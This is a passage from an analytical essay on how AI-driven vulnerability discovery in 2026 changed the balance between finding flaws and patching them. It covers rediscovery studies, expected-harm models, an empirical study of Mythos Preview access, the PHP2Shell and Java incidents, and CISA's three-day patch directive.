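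This is good evidence that searching can use up the flaws in a program, though slowly. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. The study could not measure how many people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. OpenBSD's developers also care more about security than most, which is why Ozment and Schechter chose it. They reasoned that if OpenBSD was not running out of flaws, probably no other software was.

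In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable, although recent code was not necessarily more secure than old code.

Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. It also found 271 flaws in Firefox, where Shi and colleagues had found the number of remaining flaws falling up to 2020. Both results are consistent with the earlier studies, which estimated how many flaws people were still likely to report with the methods of the time. A better method can find hundreds of flaws in a program even when an older one would find almost none.

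### Sparse, plentiful or uneven

The same disagreement came up in 2014 over whether the US government should keep flaws secret for spying or have them fixed. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) wrote that the answer depends on how many flaws exist. If they are sparse, each fix leaves attackers with less to exploit. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find hardly slows the Chinese.

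Dan Geer, a security researcher, thought software vulnerabilities were scarce enough to buy up. In a keynote speech that Kill Screen reproduces, he proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing price for newly found flaws and publish them all. He said that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of six thousand is undetectable.

Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 20 are easy. A skilled searcher has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.5% chance of finding each of the rest, and so finds about 15. A second searcher with the same skill would find about a third of those 15. If every flaw were equally hard to find, a second searcher who also found about 15 flaws would find only 1.5% of the first searcher's. If flaws vary in difficulty,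 Rescorla's assumption that they are found in random order makes rediscovery look much rarer than it is.

Because some flaws are easier to find than others, r also differs between flaws. In the example, any given attacker had an even chance of finding an easy flaw that the defender removed. Rescorla's argument is strongest for hard flaws, because publishing one tells attackers about something they would probably have missed. Flaws that only the best AI model can find are hard in this sense until attackers have an equally good model.

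Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. Flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as OpenSSL and Chrome, so finding them makes those programs safer. But there is so much code in the world, and it grows so quickly, that fixing flaws in random household devices does not noticeably reduce the total. On this view, buying flaws as Geer proposed could make a browser safer but could never cover all software.

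### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have tried to measure rediscovery directly, by counting how often two people independently find the same flaw.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | 182 in Microsoft products, credited to outside finders, 2002–04 | another independent report before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | more than 2,600 in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | a report of the same flaw by a different party | 12.7% |
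| RAND, 2017 | zero-days that their finders had kept private | somebody else makes the flaw public within a year | 5.7% |

Ozment identified 14 flaws in Microsoft software that two or three people had reported independently, and confirmed this with the finders or from their published reports. The true rate of independent rediscovery was probably higher, because Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months, after which nobody could claim to have discovered the flaw, and because it may not have credited every finder.

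Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched vendors' records for duplicate reports. Rediscovery rates ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, as one would expect if a few flaws are much easier to find than the rest. They had published higher figures for Chrome and Firefox a few months earlier but had to correct them. Many of the supposed duplicates in Chrome were automatic reports from Google's testing software or repeat reports from the same person.

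The RAND study, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, looked at flaws that people had found and kept secret. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* describes the 5.7% as the share that foreign governments and other intruders had discovered. That overstates what anyone could measure, because an intruder who finds a flaw and keeps it secret leaves no trace in such data. Flashpoint quotes RAND's estimate that an average of 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of these flaws and their public disclosure.

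Much of the gap between 5.7% and 12.7% is probably because the studies cover different flaws. Vendors receive reports of both easy and hard flaws, often from people competing for the same reward. Someone who wants to keep a zero-day for years has reason to choose one that others are unlikely to notice. RAND also counted only flaws that became public, while Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports that vendors had received in private.

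None of these rates is a direct estimate of r. They cover a year or less, or only the time a vendor needed for a patch, while an unreported flaw can stay in use for a decade. If 5.7% of hidden flaws became known each year, 44% would be known within ten years, which exceeds the 40% threshold in the example above. The rates also mostly count researchers finding the same flaws as other researchers. The one figure about a spy agency's flaws comes from a leak of NSA tools. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That would be a rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because outsiders don't know how the five compare with the rest of the agency's collection.

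Ozment estimated a 7.7% chance of rediscovery, which is not negligible but is too low to reverse Rescorla's conclusion. At that rate, publishing a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks do at least twelve times as much harm as public ones. Before AI, the strong claim that publishing does more harm than good was therefore at least arguable for many flaws in slowly updated software.

### The same tools find the same flaws

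Ozment listed the use of similar tools as one likely cause of rediscovery. In 2026 thousands of people began to search the same programs with a handful of AI models, and maintainers soon noticed that different people were finding the same flaws.

Willy Tarreau, lead developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes traffic between web servers, said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. In a passage that Willison quotes, he said duplicate reports now arrived daily, which had never happened before, from people using perhaps slightly different tools.

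Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained in May of "different people finding the same things with the same tools." According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), new kernel documentation notes that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Torvalds advised anyone who finds a bug with AI to assume that somebody else has found it too.

Different organisations' tools also find some of the same flaws. Garrity notes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws, discovered one in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Several other entries in Anthropic's public list show a patch released before Anthropic's report, though some maintainers may have fixed the flaw by chance or found it themselves. Duplicates among Anthropic's own reports don't show overlap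 between organisations.

Many home routers use a program called dnsmasq to look up internet addresses. According to a statement quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified code patterns matching four of six flaws that the program's maintainer later fixed. That rate is far above any in the table, but six flaws are too few to generalise from, and a matching pattern may be less than a full discovery.

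These examples show that rediscovery has become common, though nobody has yet measured the current rate. Maintainers notice duplicates most in popular programs that many people scan, and only one person may still be scanning an obscure program. AI tools also don't always find the same flaws. Other models had missed the wolfSSL flaw that Mythos Preview found.

The duplicates so far come from people who report what they find. But attackers can run similar tools and have good reason to search the same widely used programs, so delay matters even before anyone publishes a flaw. When Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, Garrity estimated that the company would need about 2.4 years to work through the rest at the same pace, and expected other people to find many of them in the meantime.

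Frequent duplicate reports count against the strong claim, because they mean attackers could probably find the flaws too. But they give some support to the weak claim that faster deployment now helps more than further discovery, since repeat reports of a flaw only add work for the maintainer.

### Weighing the two harms

Rescorla's test assumes that attackers exploit every flaw that defenders publish. In fact they ignore most of them, so a fuller comparison needs two probabilities. Let p be the chance that attackers would find and use the flaw themselves, and q the chance that they exploit it after disclosure. Finding the flaw helps if

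p × (harm from a zero-day) > q × (harm to owners who have not yet updated)

Suppose a zero-day would do 100 units of harm, including attacks that continue after the fix comes out, and attacks after an ordinary disclosure would do 40. Let p be the chance of a zero-day if the flaw is left unfound, and q the chance of attacks after disclosure if it is found. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the expected harm is 10 units from leaving the flaw unfound and 0.4 from finding it, so finding it is much better. If p stays at 0.1 but q is 0.5, the expected harm from finding it rises to 20 units, and leaving it alone is better.

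Attackers have little use for most flaws however they learn of them, so p and q are both low. Cyentia found evidence of attacks on only 2% of published flaws, but setting q at 0.02 without also lowering p would overstate how often finding flaws helps. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws, of which only two are worth attacking, and attackers exploit both after disclosure, doing 80 units of harm. Had defenders found nothing, attackers would have done 200 units of harm if they had discovered both flaws, and proportionately less if they were less likely to discover them. Because the other 98 flaws do no harm either way, the defenders' work breaks even if attackers had a 40% chance of discovering each of the two, the same threshold as in Rescorla's version.

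AI raises both probabilities. It raises q because it can turn a fix or an advisory into a working attack, and p because it can also find flaws without a fix or an advisory to work from. The table starts with a flaw that attackers want and shows how the balance shifts. In the last two rows, installing fixes faster also reduces the harm from a zero-day, because part of that harm occurs after the fix is released.

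| Situation | p | q | Expected harm if defenders do not find the flaw | If they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers work by hand | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| AI helps them exploit published flaws | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| AI also helps them search | 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| AI searches well | 0.6 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| AI helps them search, but owners update twice as fast | 0.3 | 1 | 24 | 20 |
| AI helps only with published flaws, but owners update eight times as fast | 0.1 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 |

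The probability q can't exceed 1, so in this example publishing a flaw causes at most 40 units of harm. The harm from leaving it alone can rise to 100 units as attackers get better at searching. Once p passes 0.4, finding the flaw is better whatever q is.

It also matters that AI learned to exploit known flaws before it learned to find new ones. GPT-4 could exploit most known flaws from their descriptions but hardly any without them, so it raised q far more than p, which supported the strong claim. Models that can search entire programs unaided have since raised p, and the many duplicate reports suggest a large increase. For widely used software that attackers can scan as easily as defenders can, p may already be high enough to make the strong claim false. The claim is more plausible for flaws that only a restricted model can find, during the months before attackers get a comparable one.

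The last two rows show why faster deployment and discovery complement each other. When owners install fixes quickly, a newly published flaw does little harm, so defenders benefit from finding even flaws that attackers would probably have missed. For a program that updates itself, such as desktop Firefox, discovery can be worthwhile even when p is quite small. Rescorla made the same point in 2004, noting that wider use of automatic patching would make disclosure look more attractive.

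On a device that can never receive a fix, the two harms are equal, so finding the flaw helps only if p is greater than q, meaning that publishing the flaw makes attackers less likely to use it. That will almost never be true.

### Whether the supply runs out

If discovery is a one-off clearance of old mistakes, owners will face a few bad years and then have fewer flaws to fix. Dontje expects something like this. Most of the new flaws come from old code in widely used products, and the amount of such code is finite. When researchers discover a new kind of flaw, reports of it surge and later subside. Dontje takes this as a sign that the present wave will also level off once developers have repaired the old code and routinely check new code with AI. Ozment described a small example from 2004, when researchers examined how graphics software reads image files and published 22 flaws in three months.

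Torvalds is also fairly optimistic, calling AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*.

A commenter quoted on LWN (2026), a news site about Linux, suggests that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, so the backlog of old bugs may be shrinking. The reader who quoted the comment added that this depends on checking new code just as thoroughly before accepting it.

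In a simple model of a clearance, programmers add 100 flaws a month to a large body of software, and searchers find 1% of the hidden flaws each month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 10,000, at which point searchers find 100 a month, as many as programmers add. If AI raises the share found to 10%, searchers find 1,000 flaws in the first month, about 350 a month after a year, and about 170 a month after two years. The rate eventually returns to 100 a month, but only 1,000 flaws remain hidden.

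Faghani's model replenishes its pool in the same way. After such a clearance, attackers would have far fewer flaws left to find, even though defenders would be finding no more than before AI. If AI-written code doubled the number of new flaws to 200 a month, the pool would settle at 2,000, still a fifth of its original size.

The public counts don't yet show whether the stock of flaws is being cleared. New CVEs rose by about 2,000 between September and October 2026 but by only about 200 between October and November, and Microsoft's monthly total fell. A shortage of flaws could explain this, but so could a shortage of people to check candidates, since Anthropic alone had about 28,000 unexamined. The November scan of curl is better evidence of depletion, because most of what it found was trivial. But curl is a single, heavily searched project, and a better model could find a new batch of flaws,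 as Mythos Preview did in Firefox.

New code could also keep adding to the supply of flaws. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted about 33 reported flaws per million lines of code added in one early release, compared with about 9 per million in the original code. They suspected the new code drew more scrutiny because much of it handled encryption. If AI lets programmers write several times as much code with the same density of flaws, they will add several times as many flaws, but they may add fewer than they do now if they also use AI to check the code before release.

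In 2014, after hearing of web applications so large that only machines could have written them, Geer thought that machine-made flaws might change the case for buying up every flaw, but could not say whether they would strengthen or weaken it.

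## What happened to attacks as discovery sped up in 2026

In the records so far for 2026, the number of newly published flaws that attackers exploited rose much less than the number disclosed. The two should have risen roughly in step if faster discovery mainly gives attackers more flaws to exploit. From September, however, authorities in several countries reported far more attacks than before, and the best study of the question covers too little of the autumn to explain them.

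### Thirteen organisations with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing created something close to an experiment, because some software makers received Mythos Preview in April and others could not get it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large US organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms. The 13 are the programme's 12 launch partners, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, plus IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms never had access, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025.

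The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose that after the launch the firms with access published three times as many flaws as before, and the Chinese firms one and a half times as many. The growth that both groups share presumably had a general cause, such as better public AI tools. The remaining doubling is the estimated effect of access. Apart from random error, Mosk's equation for the number of flaws N that a firm publishes in a month is

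log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × Access

Here α is the firm's usual level, δ is the effect of anything that moved every firm's count that month, and Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimated β at 0.784 for October 2025 to September 2026. Since exp(0.784) is about 2.2, access was associated with a rise of about 120% in published flaws, or roughly 36 more a month for an average firm that had been publishing 29.

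This assumes that without the model both groups would have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant difference in their growth in the months before the launch, and no effect when testing a made-up launch date a year earlier. The groups are still poorly matched, since two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than two fifths of the Chinese firms' flaws. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China instead, the rise was only about 40%. That comparison stops in May because some of those companies may have gained access to the model in June.

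The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%, and the number that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so vendors were not mainly publishing old reports.

Access to Mythos Preview can directly explain only part of the increase. The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month before the launch and 32 after, an increase that accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. Most of these reports came from people whom no vendor had credited in 2024, so public AI tools had probably drawn newcomers to well-known software.

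Established researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Giving the model to 13 organisations therefore also increased discovery at vendors that did not have it, some of which may be slower to fix flaws.

### Vendors did not slow down

Mosk also tested whether the surge in findings delayed fixes. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor releases a fix. In a sample of 658 flaws, the Glasswing firms became no slower relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The Linux distributors Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software.

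These figures cover only publicly disclosed flaws, nearly all of which were disclosed with a fix. Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Vendors may have fixed the flaws they chose to work on at their usual speed while thousands of others waited. Mosk accepts that repair may be the bottleneck for those waiting flaws. Some of the world's richest software companies are also a poor guide to how a volunteer project would cope.

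### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Mosk tracked attacks by combining CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws with VulnCheck's longer list. The table shows how the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited changed relative to each comparison group. The starting percentages differ because the two comparisons cover different periods.

| Exploited | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large firms elsewhere |
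|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points from 1.6% (may be chance) |
| Within three months | down 0.8 points from 1.7% (may be chance) | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| By the day of publication | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

Mosk calls the flaws in the last row zero-days. Their number stayed at about four a month, so this count does not show that defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months also did not change significantly, at about 6.5 a month before and after the launch.

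The share of disclosed flaws under attack fell because the total grew. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.65%, which is nearly 0.8 points of the 0.9-point fall that Mosk estimated. Vendors learn of many zero-days by noticing an attack, but flaws found by scanning code are usually not under attack, so adding thousands of them lowers the share even if it prevents no attacks.

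The unchanged number of exploited flaws is still evidence against the strong claim that further discovery leaves defenders worse off. The extra flaws looked dangerous enough to attract attackers. EPSS, a public forecasting system, gave them about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones, and the number with published exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk thinks attackers did not visibly exploit more flaws because they can use only so many at once and choose the most rewarding. Whether publishing a flaw does more harm than good depends on how likely attackers are to exploit it after disclosure and how likely they were to find it unaided. The result suggests that the first probability was low for the extra flaws, but the study does not measure the second.

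The result is weaker than it first appears, and Mosk acknowledges most of the reasons. The count of exploited flaws comes from the comparison with the 26 large firms, which ends with flaws published in May, so it covers only two months after the launch and about 13 exploited flaws. Disclosures had risen by about two thirds by then. If attackers had exploited the extra flaws at the same rate as the earlier ones, the count would have risen from 6.5 a month to about 11. Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate change, so a rise of that size might have gone undetected.

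The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for attacks. In the study's main 12 months, attackers exploited only eight flaws in their products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also emerges a median of 175 days after publication, while for Glasswing firms it typically appears on the day of publication. Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established."

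There are no data on whether anyone installed the fixes. Many of the 13 organisations' products update themselves, so attackers may have ignored the extra flaws partly because few vulnerable machines remained. If so, fast deployment worked, and the attackers' behaviour would be weak evidence about flaws in software that owners update by hand.

### Twice as many CVEs and a third more exploited flaws

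Across the software industry, disclosures grew much faster than known exploitation. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, by Rosendahl (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that by the end of September the number of CVEs was 105% higher than a year earlier, while the number of flaws added to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws was 37% higher.

Additions to the catalogue per published CVE fell by a third, yet attackers were using over a third more flaws than the year before. The falling share can mislead, because a company's safety depends on how many flaws attackers use. Attackers with 137 ways in instead of 100 are more dangerous, however many unused flaws vendors also publish.

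Additions to the catalogue had already grown by 30% in 2025, when discovery was much slower. Another 30% rise would have put the 2026 total only about 5% below the actual figure. VulnCheck added only about 12% more flaws to its list in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025.

A third of the flaws that CISA added to its catalogue had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl takes as a sign that owners never installed the fixes. Among the flaws with 2026 numbers, 29% were added on the day they became public, compared with 27% in 2025. If attackers had begun to find many more flaws themselves, that share should have risen sharply.

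CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws covers some kinds of software much better than others. In Mosk's data, it had listed 72% of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws, but only 16% of those from the thousands of vendors outside the comparison groups. The catalogue could therefore miss a large rise in attacks on website add-ons or household routers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and the types of flaws they find. This is compatible with Talos's figures, since attackers can speed up without using many more flaws.

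All these counts will rise as evidence comes in. For the vendors outside Mosk's comparison groups, only 66% of the exploited flaws had shown signs of attack within 90 days of publication. Nearly a third of the CVEs published by the end of November came out in October and November, too recently for a fair count of attacks on them. The benefits of discovery also take time to show. Before Mythos Preview existed, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used over the summer, so removing hidden flaws in April could not have prevented many of them.

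### The rise in attacks from September

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026).

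According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from under 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

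None of these accounts gives the number of attacks that used a flaw with a fix already available. The British agency's remark about good practice suggests that many did, but good practice also includes strong passwords, limits on staff access and training against fraudulent emails. Japan's regulator counts breaches by unauthorised access, which can begin with a stolen password rather than a software flaw. One break-in at a shared supplier might also lead many of its customers to file reports.

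These warnings can be accurate even though CISA's catalogue is growing slowly, because the catalogue lists each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. If AI lets attackers try the same hundred flaws on ten times as many companies, attacks could rise tenfold without the catalogue growing at all. Murphy and Stone predicted something like this in 2025, when they warned that AI would make badly defended firms worth attacking. The British description of familiar attacks carried out faster and more cheaply fits their prediction well.

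In that case the autumn rise supports the weak claim, that faster deployment now helps more than further discovery, at least where the attacks used flaws that had fixes. It gives little support to the strong claim, because attackers with cheap AI tools would have had plenty of older flaws to use even if defenders had found nothing new in 2026. More recent disclosures may have added to the rise by giving attackers a better selection of flaws. To separate the two effects, investigators would have to publish, for a large sample of break-ins, which flaw the attacker used and when its fix came out.

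### Five days in October

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, looked like the disaster that pessimists predict. They let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in, and PHP runs about 70% of websites. The Hacker News, a security news site, credits the discovery to researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif. The researchers had planned to publish the details on 22 October.

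The flaws did not stay secret until PHP released the fix. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Details and a demonstration attack leaked on the 20th. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on the company's network of sensors, reports that a sensor first blocked an attempt at 10:37 UTC on the 21st. The CVE entries appeared at 13:34, and PHP released the fix at 14:00. By then, CrowdSec's customers had faced attempts from 18 IP addresses.

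CISA urged owners to patch immediately, though it had not yet seen exploitation itself, as gHale reports in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (2026). On 22 October the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks. Japanese banks went offline, although German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attack that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). That morning, CrowdSec saw 405 new addresses in five hours. Most had recently been used in attacks through another flaw, React2Shell, so this was probably an existing operation switching targets.

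On 23 October the operators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, joined the PHP2Shell attacks, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). By the end of 25 October, CrowdSec had counted 1,187 attacking addresses. Half had sent only one request, although the known attack methods need several. About 130 new addresses appeared each day over the weekend, compared with 612 on Thursday 22 October.

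The first well-documented successful attacks were on decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 break-ins on these servers, which were deliberately configured to make the attack easier. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* adds that as of 26 October there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real target. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Sophos, another security company, also retracted a claim of successful exploitation.

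CISA added both flaws to its catalogue that evening and gave federal agencies until Thursday to patch. When asked what it had seen, the agency pointed to its rule that failed attempts count as exploitation. A day later, the mass attacks many had feared still did not appear to have happened, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

If failed attempts count, attackers began using these two flaws four days before the fix, but five days after it no break-in at a real organisation had been confirmed. The catalogue still lists both flaws the same way as flaws that let criminals into thousands of companies. Successful attacks may also have gone undetected, because a skilled attacker who broke in during October would have had good reason to stay quiet.

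The difficulty of the attack probably protected most websites that week. The public exploits did not work against a default installation, partly because operating systems randomize where programs' code and data sit in memory. For React2Shell, which was easier to exploit, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased PHP exploit that works reliably on ordinary configurations. If others can build one too, the difficulty has only given owners more time to patch.

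### How many PHP servers got the fix

PHP released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5. *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) reports that about three in four PHP services that reveal their version run 8.1 or older, so at most about a quarter could install the official fix directly. The rest had to move to a newer version of PHP, which can break a website, or rely on a company that maintains its own fixes for old versions. Servers that hide their version may be better maintained, so the proportion for all websites could differ.

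Even owners of supported versions spent the first day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had arrived, InfoQ reports. They also had to restart every PHP process, because running processes would keep using the old code.

The October news reports do not give the share of servers that had the fix on any date, so they cannot be used to compare patching with attacks over time. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows internet-facing PHP services daily and records when each one first shows a fixed version. This is the kind of data needed for that comparison, but it can miss fixes that do not change the version number a server displays. Different companies' counts of exposed PHP systems also disagreed enough for Censys to publish an explanation (Lake, 2026, *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else*).

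Even owners who installed the fix within an hour were soon exposed again. Two days later, somebody published another PHP flaw that let attackers run commands, and owners had no fix for nearly four weeks, until PHP announced updates on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day's release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Because that repair had been hurried, owners who had already installed it had to update again.

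### A Java flaw for under $200

A serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, led to an emergency on 17 November. Quang Luong of Calif, one of the companies behind the PHP discovery, had found it in about an hour, for less than $200, by searching Java's code with OpenAI's Codex. The flaw is in code that speeds up the decoding of a common text format on certain processors. A short malformed message makes the program write past the end of its allotted memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to take control of the server. Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that AI agents then wrote most of Calif's attacks with almost no help.

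Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone is weak here, because an attacker with the same tool and $200 could have found this one in an afternoon.

The disclosure went more smoothly than PHP's. Early on the 17th, only an unconfirmed report of the flaw had appeared, alongside news that Oracle, Java's main vendor, would fix 11 other flaws that day (The Hacker News, 2026, *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today*). Calif published its findings the same day but withheld the details needed to attack particular products. Oracle released the corrected versions that afternoon, along with an update covering 652 flaws across its products. By late evening, CISA was urging owners to install the corrected versions. Otto knew of no attacks at that point, and CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue.

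Many owners could not use Oracle's fix. *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), an 18 November alert from Sweden's cybersecurity response team, CERT-SE, lists seven other distributions of Java with the same flaw, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Red Hat's. CERT-SE warns that products with Java built in may be affected too. Calif had shown how to break into one such product, Keycloak, which manages logins for other software. A company that runs one of these products may have to wait for the product's maker to adopt the fix, much as router owners do with wolfSSL.

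Gal Elbaz, an executive at the security company Oligo, told Otto that building a first exploit had taken only hours, but that attackers would still have to adapt it to each target's hardware and settings. Both accounts date from the first two days, when nobody could know how many owners would install the fix before attackers adapted the exploit.

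## Ways to shorten the lag or live with it

Vendors, owners and governments can shorten some of these delays. Where they can't, an owner can still make an unfixed system harder to attack.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for owners | deployment lag | staff time and hurried installation |
| More frequent releases | the wait between a finished fix and its release | more testing and restarts |
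| Updates installed by the vendor | deployment lag | owners lose control of the timing |
| Blocking attacks or isolating systems | the exposure window, while the flaw remains | blocked users and lost services |
| Reporting flaws more slowly | the maintainer's queue | known flaws stay unreported for longer |
| Giving defenders powerful tools first | attackers' chance of finding a flaw before the fix is installed | defenders without access fall behind |

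### A three-day limit for US agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian executive branch agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (*BOD 26-04*, 2026), does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA issued it partly because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

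Agencies rank each flaw by answering four questions. Is it in the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws? Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet? Can attackers automate every step of the attack? Does a successful attack give total or only partial control of the system? CISA publishes answers to all but the second question, which each agency has to answer for itself.

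The answers can combine in 16 ways, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full. They reduce to a few rules:

| "Yes" or "total" answers | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only the KEV listing | 14 days |
| Only public exposure, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | until the system's next major upgrade or rebuild |

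If a flaw in the three-day group is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

Only about 1% of the flaws on federal agencies' systems need fixing within three days, and more than 60% can wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA therefore ordered agencies to focus on fixing the few flaws that attackers are likely to use. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that limit.

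In *After Cheap Discovery*, the independent researcher Sistany (2026) agrees that agencies have to prioritise but criticises how CISA ranks flaws. A deep design flaw in an internal system can fall to the bottom of the list, where it has no fixed deadline. Attackers can read the published criteria and work out which flaws agencies are likely to leave unfixed.

An agency's time to patch starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, or when the agency finds the flaw on a machine and updates a dashboard shared with CISA, whichever comes first. Starting the deadline when an agency finds a flaw could reward agencies for not looking. Sistany thinks the dashboard largely prevents this, because most agencies report to it automatically and CISA would notice if one scanned less.

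### Ivanti Sentry, June 2026

The new limit had its first test within a day. Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between employees' phones and a company's internal systems, such as email. On Tuesday 9 June, Ivanti published an advisory on CVE-2026-10520, a flaw that let an attacker take full control of some gateways without logging in. Researchers at the security company watchTowr compared the old and new versions to work out the flaw, then published technical details.

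By 5:30 a.m. US Eastern time on Thursday, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, had seen many attempted attacks based on watchTowr's demonstration. Shadowserver could see 19 vulnerable gateways, and attackers had put back doors in at least two, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Ivanti Sentry flaw allows root-level remote code execution (CVE-2026-10520)* (2026). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue that day and gave agencies three days to patch it, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*. The deadline fell on a Sunday, five days after the advisory.

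The table compares possible deadlines, counting from the advisory and assuming that attacks began on day 2.

| Deadline | Last day to install | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after CISA's listing | 16 | 14 |
| Three days after the listing | 5 | 3 |
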